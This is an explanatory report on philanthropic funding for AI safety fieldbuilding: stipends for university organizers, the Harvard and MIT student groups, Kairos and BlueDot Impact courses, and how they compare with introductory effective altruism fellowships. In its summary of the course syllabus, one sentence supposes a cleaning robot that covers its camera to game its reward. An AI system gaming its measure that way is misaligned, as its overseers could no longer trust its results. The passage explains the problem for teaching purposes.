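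Salaries are small compared with the money each person handles. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy offered grantmakers on the team about $124,000 to $154,000 a year and expected each of them, after their first year, to be responsible for more than $10 million in grants annually. Their pay would be about 1.5% of that sum or less, so the cost of hiring is unlikely to limit the team.

Finding and managing suitable people is harder. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned. Some of its best grantmakers had come straight from university, but the number of experienced managers it had limited how many beginners it could take on. In spring 2026 it wanted to hire at least ten people across five teams, and it extended the application deadline by a week because too few had applied.

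For a time, Zabel's team gave much more money than the team for technical AI safety research. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for that research in 2022, roughly a quarter of what Zabel's team gave. The other AI work has since grown, and the AI policy team alone directed over $140 million in 2025, nearly as much as the capacity-building team.

### Spending plans for 2026

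In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote, in a post advertising jobs on its AI teams, that it expected to give around $1 billion from Good Ventures for AI that year, and more from other donors. In its main job advertisement, it gave the same $1 billion as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together. Both may be rounded versions of one plan. If biosecurity received $150 million, for example, $850 million would be left for AI, which is still roughly $1 billion.

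By September the larger estimate looked more accurate. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $351 million in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August alone. It had also given more than $150 million for biosecurity so far that year, which it counted separately. According to Berger's letter on 2025, the organization gave just over $1 billion to all causes that year, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

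Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the rush: transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors might soon enter the field. It argued that money today is worth more to organizations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans. After FTX's collapse, a reader had similarly argued that a funder should spend more now if it expects plenty of money later. Coefficient Giving still expected to reject many good proposals. In early 2024 it had wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some catastrophic-risk funding in the FTX years, which is harder when approving very large grants quickly.

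It is uncertain how much of the $1 billion will go to capacity building. The team's $150 million in 2025 equaled about 43% of the money for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, although some of the team's grants were unrelated to AI. The same proportion would give the team over $400 million in 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because several of the largest grants Coefficient Giving announced in September went to research organizations.

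## Paying for student groups and their organizers

In summer 2022 Open Philanthropy began paying students by the hour to run university groups. Its University Organizer Fellowship replaced a similar program at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) but covered many more kinds of group. Bergal and Zabel explained that August that organizers at any university in the world could apply, whether their group discussed effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, forecasting or AI safety. Effective altruism groups that focused mainly on people and animals alive today were also eligible, although the money came from the longtermist budget.

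### What the fellowship paid for

Applicants did not need experience and did not have to be students. Open Philanthropy typically paid them at these rates:

| Organizer | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate, part-time | $21–27 an hour | £15–19 an hour |
| Anyone else, part-time | $25–32 an hour | £18–23 an hour |
| Full-time | $5,500–7,000 a month | £4,000–5,000 a month |

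Full-time organizers in the US also received $10,000 a year for health insurance, and stipends could be up to 25% higher for work that required technical knowledge, for example of AI. That puts the top of the usual range at $115,000 a year. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week at $24 an hour would receive $10,800 over a 30-week academic year.

Open Philanthropy calculated each stipend from the hours the organizer expected to work and generally paid it as a lump sum. The organizers were grantees rather than employees. In an early description of the program, Open Philanthropy also promised them money for "personal productivity improvements". Groups commonly received another $2,000 to $40,000 a year for food, supplies and other expenses.

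Zabel said the organizers led discussions of difficult subjects, mentored and managed other students, planned large events and handled personal conflicts, usually without a full-time manager or mentor of their own. They could spend up to 10% of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for instance by reading machine learning papers.

Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded, cared about the group, would not put people off, and understood the group's subject or at least knew what they didn't understand. She worried more about ambitious organizers who understood the ideas poorly than about unambitious ones, because the ambitious ones could misrepresent the ideas to more people. She was less strict in remote places, where few people had heard of these ideas and a better organizer was unlikely to come along soon. By August 2022, her team had offered money to 47 of the 78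 organizers it had evaluated directly.

The fellowship's grants from 2022 to 2024 totaled about $6.8 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*. The money went to organizers in more than 100 places, including Hanoi and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. It was a small share of what the team gave away in those years.

Open Philanthropy offered organizers money but little guidance. CEA's University Group Accelerator Program provided both to early-stage groups, but in 2023 it generally covered EA groups and not AI safety groups. Founders of EA groups could therefore combine an Open Philanthropy stipend with CEA coaching, while founders of AI safety groups had to look elsewhere for advice. Bergal had noticed the gap in 2022, when she listed useful projects that nobody was clearly responsible for. These included good materials for groups outside effective altruism,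 and residencies in which someone helps new organizers in person at the start of the year.

She also wrote that Open Philanthropy did not intend to "cover" student groups, and she encouraged others to support them. Even so, at least one other funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, stopped most of its funding for university groups. In *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, it referred organizers to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship and to CEA.

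### From effective altruism to AI safety at Harvard and MIT

Zabel hoped that AI safety groups would attract students with little interest in moral philosophy, an idea she had set out in her memo a month earlier. She also thought groups were strongest when their organizers were especially interested in the subject. Paying organizers well might look less strange in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with high salaries, whereas an EA group implicitly claims to know the best use of money.

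Students at Harvard had already started such a group. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, it followed a semester of outreach about existential risk, most likely in autumn 2021, when organizers handed out copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners. Scott and Wall-Feng reported in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a feature in the student newspaper, that Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded the team in 2022. The team was not an EA organization, though many members of Harvard's EA group worked with it.

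The founders wanted a more focused mission and a group open to people with different motives. They invited students they knew were interested in AI safety, and asked that members be considering a career in alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Members met for dinner on Monday evenings and spent about half of each meeting silently reading research before discussing it. Within about three months, the group had more than 15 active members. The funder Worldline had supported it, and Open Philanthropy was already inviting AI safety groups to apply to its fellowship.

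Growth was much faster that autumn. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students became two large organizations in three months. Their introductory AI safety course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, in 13 groups that met weekly. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the topic. The organizers advertised through advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked members to message their friends. They presented AI safety mainly as a set of interesting technical problems and secondarily as a way to do good.

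More than a dozen organizers each worked over 10 hours a week, and several worked mostly full-time. They booked rooms, printed readings, ordered food, opened an office at Harvard and followed up with the most engaged students. They also paired 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats for a total of 85 people, with guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants said a retreat had made them significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field.

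About 60 people were still attending the introductory course near the end of term, fewer than half of those who had enrolled. Two smaller courses on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. More people dropped out at MIT, where the organizers had started later and had no office. They also thought they had put too much effort into beginners and too little into members who already knew the subject. The research program started so late that most of its students did little research.

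These early reports mostly measure attendance and enthusiasm, but some members went on to careers in the field. One student, Adam, joined the Harvard reading group, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, and later took time off from university to work at Redwood. Gabe, who became the Harvard team's director, eventually joined OpenAI. Whether his move counts as a success depends on one's view of safety researchers working at companies that build advanced AI.

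In December 2022, Davies and three other organizers founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to support the student groups and run its own programs. One of the founders, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, had earlier organized Stanford's effective altruism group. Open Philanthropy then funded the Harvard and MIT groups largely through the new organization. The main grants appear on several Open Philanthropy and several Good Ventures grant pages, all titled *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

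| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and courses, including support for both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $151,678 | Office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach at Harvard | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office for the MIT group | Good Ventures |
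| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs for both groups | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $2.9 million, equal to more than two-fifths of what the fellowship gave organizers everywhere from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave the new organization $284,629 for bootcamps and a student research program, which is not included in that total. In May 2025 members of the Harvard group, by then called the AI Safety Student Team, received support for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence with the university's Berkman Klein Center. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* puts that grant at $140,000. The Harvard and MIT groups still hold a joint retreat every semester, according to MIT AI Alignment.

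### Student groups in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, Open Philanthropy supported organizers in a dozen cities, including Maastricht and Groningen. The Dutch groups it named include Effective Altruism Utrecht, The Hague Effective Altruism and the Positive Impact Society Erasmus in Rotterdam. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen was the only Dutch group it named with AI safety in its title. Open Philanthropy adjusted stipends outside the US and UK for the local cost of living.

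The fellowship's funding averaged less than $68,000 per location over three years. At that average, the twelve Dutch cities together would have received about $800,000, less than a third of what the Harvard and MIT groups received. The real Dutch total could be quite different, but few locations are likely to have received nearly as much as the Harvard and MIT groups. Most locations got help with organizers' hours and event costs, while the Harvard and MIT groups also had offices and a separate organization to support them.

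Some student groups worked on neither effective altruism nor AI. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in England £27,363 for a biosecurity course and club events.

### Support for organizers and the move to Kairos

Other organizations trained and advised organizers. One of them, the Global Challenges Project, grew out of a small team that the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists among its grantees. The fund gave $84,000 for a year's salaries to develop student programs, and another $55,200 to two team members, Emma Abele and James Aung, to work with group organizers. It added $174,000 later that year. By then the team had run a summer program for organizers in Oxford and was advising university groups, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *September-December 2021*.

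In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $687,589 for the Global Challenges Project, more than twice those three grants combined. The money supported several projects, including a summer program for leaders of EA groups and a program that paired newer community members with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy was therefore still funding organizers of general EA groups in the year it renamed its own program after catastrophic risks.

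Kairos, a nonprofit that also runs a remote research mentorship program, took on a similar role for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* reports that Kairos received $886,285 in October 2024 for advice, workshops, residencies and mentorship. The grant paid for some of the help that Bergal had found missing two years earlier.

Late in 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop taking applications from EA groups at the end of the year and pass that work back to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It said that student groups needed a lot of attention to fund well, and CEA already knew many of the organizers through its mentoring and retreats. Good Ventures also wanted Open Philanthropy to concentrate on fewer strategies, although it had not asked for this particular change. CEA had taken over funding for the two full-time organizers of EA groups that summer. CEA's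 grants for group expenses set amounts for specific items, whereas Open Philanthropy had given groups more freedom in how they spent the money.

AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy because no other funder seemed ready to take them. They already accounted for the vast majority of the fellowship's spending outside EA groups. The remaining program became "University Group Funding". Open Philanthropy described it as covering group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $10,000 a year, and stipends for graduate students. It no longer paid undergraduates for their time.

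In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed that program as well and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) described Kairos's new program as a combination of money and mentorship that a smaller organization could adapt to each group. Kairos also expected the program to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track.

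The handover gave AI safety organizers one place to go for both money and advice, which they had lacked in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* now directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, but it names no new funder for other student clubs, such as the forecasting and biosecurity clubs that the closed program had accepted. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million in 2026, more than seven times the fellowship's total for 2022 to 2024, though Kairos also runs programs other than its support for groups.

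### The argument over paying organizers

In 2022 Zabel argued that better pay could produce better groups. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. She wrote that a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

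For an organizer who works 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500. If it increases the chance of a very strong group by 5 percentage points, each additional very strong group costs $90,000. If such a group has ten strong members and a median one has four, the raise costs $15,000 for each extra strong member, which is a low price assuming the group changes that person's career. But the 5-point improvement was hypothetical, and Zabel called higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

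She had also heard many stories of promising people who lost interest or chose other work because the pay was low. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that when he learned in 2019 about CEA's grants for community builders, organizing seemed a much better use of his time than teaching.

Open Philanthropy later surveyed the organizers it funded. They said that stipends had, on average, noticeably but not enormously increased their motivation, hours and how effective they felt. Some said they could not have organized at all without the money. Recipients have a reason to say stipends help, but these organizers also reported drawbacks, which makes their answers more credible.

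Open Philanthropy's stipends paid for some hours that students would have worked for free, so the survey does not show that the stipends were good value. Suppose a student is paid $24 an hour for 15 hours a week. If the student would have volunteered for 5 hours anyway, the extra 10 hours cost $36 each. If the student would have volunteered for 12, the extra 3 cost $120 each. Stipends therefore add the most organizing time per dollar when they go to students who could not otherwise afford to organize.

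Weronika, who organized an EA group alone, said that a stipend was the most important thing that let her set it up. She could not have combined a degree, a job and the group, and she feared that without stipends only well-off students would lead groups. Another commenter guessed that few organizers had applied out of hardship. A third replied that ordinary students often need paid work, citing figures that 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and that 43% of full-time US students had jobs. This commenter added that students often serve on committees without pay, but usually for only about 2 to 5 hours a week. A student who has to earn money could probably help a group for that long, but would have trouble running one alone.

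One reader suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at normal student wages. Open Philanthropy instead ended all undergraduate stipends, in both AI safety and EA groups. It kept paying graduate students because it thought their time was worth more on average and paying them looked less unusual, but this didn't help undergraduates like Weronika. CEA promised to ask part-time organizers for their views and to consider whether to pay them.

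### Appearances and sincerity

George Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, complained in 2022 that defending the movement's spending had become a large part of his first conversations with people about effective altruism. Zabel acknowledged the same year that generous stipends might look frivolous, but she preferred to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure".

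By late 2024, Zabel's former team at Open Philanthropy had become more worried about how the stipends looked. Organizers reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them. Few other student groups paid their organizers, and Open Philanthropy thought students who were already discussing unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid. It ended the stipends for undergraduates, a decision it called "tough and non-obvious". This included undergraduates who organized AI safety groups, where Zabel had hoped good pay would look normal.

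Oliver Habryka objected that making less effective grants in order to look frugal wastes money. He also thought organizers would find it harder to explain a policy that compromised the principles their groups taught. Another commenter called this circular, because a funder that counts harm to a group's reputation may still be choosing the grants it expects to do the most good. A third pointed out that an organizer's main task is to attract people to altruism, so a stipend that makes the group seem less altruistic weakens the work it pays for. Habryka's objection is strongest if stipends greatly improved the groups. Open Philanthropy's survey suggests a smaller benefit, and it did not measure how many students stayed away because organizers were paid.

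Payment could also attract organizers who did not share the group's goals. "We're funding work, not feelings," Zabel wrote, but she thought shared goals mattered in practice because the results of organizing were hard to measure. A less committed organizer might leave for a better-paid job or use the group for another purpose. She hoped a larger staff would screen such people out, which is difficult when applicants have a better chance of being funded if they sound committed.

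A funder that values student groups for the people they send into particular careers may encourage organizers to prioritize the number of recruits, even without setting a quota. In its published application, Open Philanthropy asked about hours, roles and plans and mentioned no recruitment target. Bergal advised organizers to build a small core of members who had good discussions rather than spend most of their time attracting more people. Asked to choose, she said she would rather organizers be more truth-seeking than more ambitious.

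Harvard's AI safety team was still drawn toward numbers. Its founders described their programs as a funnel that ends in more safety researchers, and the size of the applicant pool later drew effort away from the training and research they had planned. Unpaid organizers might well have done the same, because a large number of applicants is an obvious sign of success.

### Members who cared about other causes

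Zazie Huml joined Harvard's general EA group and found that it "was only focused on longtermism and AI". It had no major global health initiative, though its introductory course covered the subject. Huml at first concluded that the group was "not my community", but then someone in it said that members who took the initiative could get resources. Huml went on to lead several global health projects, including a study of lead exposure in poorer countries, and joined the board.

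Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president, told Scott and Wall-Feng that it tried not to favor any problem. He guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else, but mentioned that Harvard had separate organizations for other causes, such as Harvard College Animal Advocates. Another student, Harold Klapper, complained that joining a movement meant having "to buy into the whole thing". He knew a member who disliked computer science but kept studying it because it seemed the most effective choice.

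These 2023 accounts show how a general group can lose members interested in other causes, but not that stipends caused this. The organizers may have chosen to focus on AI because they believed it mattered most. Open Philanthropy's fellowship also accepted groups focused on health or animals.

Separate AI safety groups could help with this problem, because students who care mainly about AI can join those instead, and the general group can give other causes more time. At Harvard, however, the two groups shared many members, and the general group still leaned toward AI a year after the AI safety team began.

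## From introductory effective altruism fellowships to AI safety courses

Student groups spend much of their time on discussion courses. An effective altruism group usually offers an introductory fellowship, a free course of about eight weeks on how to do the most good. An AI safety group usually offers a course in a similar format that covers only the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team has supported organizations that run each kind of course.

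### Eight weeks of each

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote the standard fellowship syllabus, which local groups adapt. A Hungarian group used the version in CEA's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*. The best-known AI safety course began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) outlined the syllabus he had designed for the January to March 2022 round.

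| Week | Introductory fellowship | AGI Safety Fundamentals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Choosing among ways to help | What AGI might be and when it might arrive |
| 2 | Global poverty, and how much charities differ | How AI could acquire goals its makers did not intend |
| 3 | Animals, and who deserves moral concern | How such AI could cause a catastrophe |
| 4 | Existential risks, especially pandemics | Training AI on human examples and feedback |
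| 5 | Longtermism and forecasting | Supervising tasks too complex for a person to judge |
| 6 | Risks from AI | Looking inside neural networks; mathematical theory |
| 7 | Criticism of effective altruism | AI governance |
| 8 | Career and donation plans | Presenting a project, several weeks later |

The fellowship's core reading on AI takes 40 to 45 minutes, slightly less than its reading on global poverty. The core readings for Ngo's seven weeks of discussion take at least 12 hours, not counting an optional week on machine learning for beginners.

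The fellowship mostly teaches people to compare problems. Participants practice making rough numerical estimates and learn to judge a problem by how many individuals it affects, how little others invest in it and how much a small amount of work would help. They read Peter Singer on the equality of animals. They also write a letter to an imagined friend from the past who owns slaves or goes along with some other injustice of the time, to explore what it would take to change someone's mind about a moral question.

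Ngo's outline has nothing on poverty or animals and very little moral philosophy. It starts by explaining that engineers train a neural network by making many small adjustments that improve its score on some measure. The measure may be wrong. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could learn to cover its camera. Researchers call choosing a good measure the problem of "outer alignment". Even with the right measure, the system may learn to pursue a different goal that happened to produce high scores in training, which is the problem of "inner alignment".

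The fourth and fifth weeks cover partial solutions. In reward modeling, people judge a system's behavior, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and those predictions become the score the system is trained to improve. This fails when people can't judge the result. For example, few people would read a whole book to check a summary of it. Researchers have therefore trained models to summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries, so that a person can check each step separately.

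The Centre for Effective Altruism's online fellowship takes 3.5 hours a week, or 28 hours in total, according to its *Intro to effective altruism*. Participants spend about two hours a week reading and the rest in a discussion group of four to eight participants and a facilitator. The Hungarian group did its reading during two-hour meetings, which cut the total to 16 hours. Ngo's groups of four to six also met for an hour and a half a week, but the organizers matched participants by how much they already knew about machine learning and safety.

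The facilitators' jobs differ somewhat. CEA's facilitators guide the conversation and help participants form their own views. The current ones include a campaigner against factory farming and a corporate finance professional. A later announcement, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, said that course's facilitators would know about AI safety and be able to answer questions. Its facilitators in the 2022 round received $1,000 for two to three hours a week.

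The fellowship ends with participants still deciding which problem to work on, whereas Ngo's course focuses on AI safety from the start. In the fellowship's last session, participants write down which global problems they consider most pressing, list their three to five biggest uncertainties, and plan how to look into them over the next few weeks. They also think about which skills to test and whether to do something right away, such as donate. Participants in Ngo's course choose a project and present it to the others, because he wanted them to take "a tangible step towards contributing to the field" instead of only discussing other people's ideas.

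### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that now runs the AI course, traces its origin to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. One group discussed technical papers on AI safety. Many newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and left, and the experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. Dewi Erwan noticed the problem and began working on a syllabus with Ngo.

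The AI safety course that some effective altruists now see as a rival to the fellowship began as a program run by Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group. By late 2021 the course's most recent round had drawn about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world, and the organizers had published a separate syllabus on AI governance.

In March 2022 Zabel named AGI Safety Fundamentals as an example of the AI recruitment work her team might expand. The team had also started a program of grants to develop for-credit university courses, taught by academics, on AI and other subjects. Open Philanthropy's website hosts the syllabus for Chow and Mattsson (2024), *Effective Altruism in Theory and Practice*, an economics and philosophy course at the National University of Singapore on how best to help others, including people in poverty and animals. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that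 the course received a grant. It also suggests that the funder's interest in teaching people to compare causes outlasted the program's change of name.

In 2022 the Cambridge team founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. The team had also been running one on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for meat and other animal products. It consulted teaching experts about making discussions more engaging and began collecting opportunities for graduates to pursue. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, but no longer lists one on alternative proteins, the subject closest to the fellowship's week on animals.

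BlueDot reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It introduced monthly courses in 2025 and passed a total of 10,000 people in 2026. About half or more of them were trained after 2024, depending on whether the earlier figures are yearly counts or running totals.

BlueDot's funding grew even faster, from $5 million raised in 2024 to $25 million in 2025, and its total had reached $71 million by 2026. Bergal lists BlueDot among the capacity-building team's biggest grantees, but the total does not show how much came from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot had 20 staff and planned to grow to 50 within a year.

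The single course of 2022 has become several. Beginners can start with a two-hour self-study introduction to AI. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* strongly recommends taking the AGI Strategy course before the more specialized technical course. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* promises participants an opinion on which threats matter, early thoughts on how to address them and "concrete next steps". The technical course also ends with advice on starting to contribute, a topic that had no separate week in Ngo's 2022 outline. A software engineer who took the technical course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the unit on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had changed what he was working on.

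BlueDot Impact has also offered a short version, the *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, advertised as three hours a day for five days, a little over half the time of CEA's online fellowship. BlueDot now also runs in-person programs and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects, so a participant can get both the course and funding for the next step from the same organization.

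### What participants did afterward

BlueDot Impact's most detailed career figures come from the 2022 round. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. According to a summary of the results, *2022 AI alignment course*, the share of participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% at the start of the course to 37% when staff later checked.

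That is an increase of 105 people. BlueDot judged that about 20 of them probably entered the field because of the course, and that the other 85 were already interested and started sooner than they would have otherwise. If each of the 342 offers cost £440, the round cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each additional person working in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20.

Even £7,500 would be cheap for a new career in a field where employing a single researcher can cost many times that each year. The figure of 20 is the weak point, because BlueDot compared the same people before and after the course, during a period when the field was growing quickly and many interested people would have found jobs in it anyway. A comparison with the 108 applicants who did not receive offers would help, although they were presumably weaker candidates on average.

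The 10% effect that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses looks cautious if one trusts BlueDot's judgment about its own students. In the 2022 round, the 20 people whom BlueDot credits to the course were 19% of those who had newly entered. But that estimate covers only a few hundred people and may not hold for the thousands who came later.

Many participants do not finish. In the June 2024 round of the alignment course, 67% attended the eighth session, down from 71% in March, as Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. He thought an extra week that BlueDot had added might explain the drop. But half of the participants completed a project, up from 36%, and reviewers rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42%. So about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project in June, compared with 15% in March.

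By then participants had more help with their projects. AI Safety Fundamentals' page for that year's *AI Alignment Course* describes a project phase in which people with similar projects met online each week to review their progress. Only those who submitted a project received a certificate.

BlueDot Impact has also advertised that 25% of its graduates find impactful jobs within six months. For 10,000 people, that would be 2,500 jobs, but BlueDot claims only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both claims can be true if far fewer people graduate than enroll, or if "impactful" covers many jobs outside AI safety. The 25% therefore should not be multiplied by the number of people trained.

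BlueDot's staff have acknowledged that they can measure little soon after a course. In 2024 they identified strong participants partly by attendance, counting those who missed at most one session as highly engaged. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls its measures "highly lossy proxies for impact" and says the staff knew of many high-impact participants the measures had missed.

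### Did one course replace the other?

If students were taking the AI course instead of the fellowship, fellowship enrollment should have fallen as the AI course grew, and stayed low. CEA's figures for its online programs cover several of those years, though its counting method has changed.

| Period | People | What CEA counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2021 | over 600 | Participants |
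| 2023, to about midyear | 622 | Participants |
| 2024 | 561 | Graduates of online courses |
| 2025 | 769 | Graduates of online courses |

The 2021 figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021), published just after CEA launched these programs during the pandemic. The 2023 figure comes from its midyear update, *CEA* (2023). *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2024 and 2025 figures. The online programs attracted about as many people in one quarter of 2021 as in roughly half of 2023, which looks like a decline. The 2024 and 2025 figures exclude everyone who dropped out, so the table can't show whether participation fell from 2023 to 2024.

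Li and colleagues report that engagement with most of CEA's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, while BlueDot was growing fast. But the collapse of FTX shortly before had damaged the movement's reputation, which could also explain the decline. Both kinds of course grew in 2025, when CEA's online graduates rose by 37% and BlueDot began running courses monthly.

Fellowships at student groups recovered too. Groups that receive CEA's standard support had about 650 graduates in 2024 and about 700 in 2025. At the universities in a pilot program with more intensive support, the number of graduates rose from 113 to 235. Some of this growth occurred because CEA was supporting more groups. The pilot group at Stanford had to be revived first.

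Clear examples of organizers dropping the fellowship because they preferred an AI course are hard to find. Stanford is the closest known case, but Li and colleagues do not say why its fellowship had lapsed. In 2023, Harvard's effective altruism group offered an introductory course while its AI safety team ran an AI course. A student group at Williams College recommends the fellowship on its page *Introductory Fellowship* as the best way to learn about effective altruism, and roughly follows CEA's weekly plan. CEA was still enrolling people for rounds starting in November and December 2026.

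The AI courses probably overtook the fellowship in size. In 2024, CEA's online courses and the student groups it supported had about 1,300 graduates in total, while BlueDot trained 3,500 people. If only two-thirds of them finished, as in the June alignment course, BlueDot still had about 2,300 graduates. CEA's count leaves out fellowships at groups it did not support, but BlueDot's also leaves out AI safety courses that student groups ran on their own.

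People also move between the courses. CEA's fellowship syllabus lists AGI Safety Fundamentals as further reading for its session on AI. The EA Opportunities Board, a website of jobs and programs that CEA took over in January 2025, has advertised BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*. Ryan Kidd of MATS helped organize an effective altruism group in Queensland and then took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. Someone like Kidd is counted in the totals for both movements, and neither course drew him away from the other.

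Adam, the Harvard student who later joined Redwood Research, took a shorter route. Bergal writes that Adam had long thought superintelligent AI would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He changed his mind after joining Harvard's AI Safety Fundamentals reading group, where he also made most of his close friends. A student like Adam might once have had to join an effective altruism group to find people who took his worry seriously. The AI course does substitute for the fellowship for such students, but nobody has counted how many there are.

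### The argument for going straight to AI

The most obvious advantage of the AI course is that students spend far more time on AI. In the fellowship, a student who already wants to work on AI safety would spend most of the 28 hours on other subjects and finish with less than an hour of core reading on AI. The course also suits people who have no interest in effective altruism, whom Zabel hoped to reach when she argued in 2023 for recruiting people on the basis of the risks alone.

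BlueDot Impact designed its AGI Strategy course partly for mid-career experts in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills, and recent participants have included teachers and lawyers. A discussion of moral duties to animals might interest some of them, but it would not help them decide what to do about AI.

Short routes to a job also exist outside AI courses, including for people who have not yet chosen a cause. In 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched a four-day career bootcamp that takes 20 to 30 hours and helps participants choose among high-impact careers. According to CEA's *Find a structured way to learn, connect, and take your next steps*, the bootcamp is for accomplished professionals, typically with at least five years' experience.

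It is also uncertain how many new people the early AI courses reached. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, written by the organizers of a program that taught machine learning and AI safety, reports that 90% of the people they surveyed had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and that 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that most participants in BlueDot's March 2024 course came through referrals and that paid advertising did poorly. People tend to refer their friends, so a course that grows this way may keep drawing from the same social circles.

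By 2026 that worry was less serious. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had cited an estimate of how many people were significantly engaged in effective altruism, and by 2026 BlueDot had trained several times that many. Most of its trainees were probably not committed effective altruists, even if many had heard of the movement.

### What participants miss

The main objection is that participants never learn to compare causes. Readers also raised this objection to recruiting on the risks alone. In its introduction to the fellowship, the Centre for Effective Altruism explains that people in the movement tend to favor dividing resources among several problems because they are uncertain which matters most, though they disagree about how to divide them. It tells participants to think for themselves about these choices. Ngo's syllabus doesn't cover how AI compares with other problems.

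After the fellowship's 40 minutes of reading on AI and about as long on poverty, a student can hardly judge which problem deserves a career, and may simply adopt the organizers' view. Zabel already worried in 2022 about a glut of newer effective altruists who accepted the movement's beliefs but could not evaluate or criticize them well. Many of them would have taken the introductory course.

A longer course on one subject at least gives participants time to examine its premises, if the syllabus includes doubts about them. In a comment on Ngo's 2021 post, a participant from the first round pointed out that Ngo had made the reading "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" optional. The remaining required readings for that week assumed that AGI would pursue large-scale goals. The commenter had assumed the same before the course, and had learned from one of Ngo's essays in the program that this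 was not logically necessary. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and replaced one of the readings with part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that addresses it.

The exchange is to Ngo's credit, but the correction depended on a reader who had seen an earlier version. CEA sets aside a whole session for criticism. Participants read work by skeptics of effective altruism in advance, and they write down the strongest case against an idea from the course that they have come to accept. Ngo's outline has no such session, but an AI course could easily add one and include the case for working on something else.

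The other objection is that these courses leave some people out. Ngo expected his course to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds, and BlueDot has since begun teaching people from a wider range of professions. But the introductory fellowships served a wider range of aims. CEA's examples of what fellowship graduates have done include founding an alternative protein project at Stanford and campaigning for better food fortification in South Africa. In Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship*, students estimated their lifetime income and worked out what they could achieve with it. Even a student who never changed careers could leave that course intending to give more to charity.

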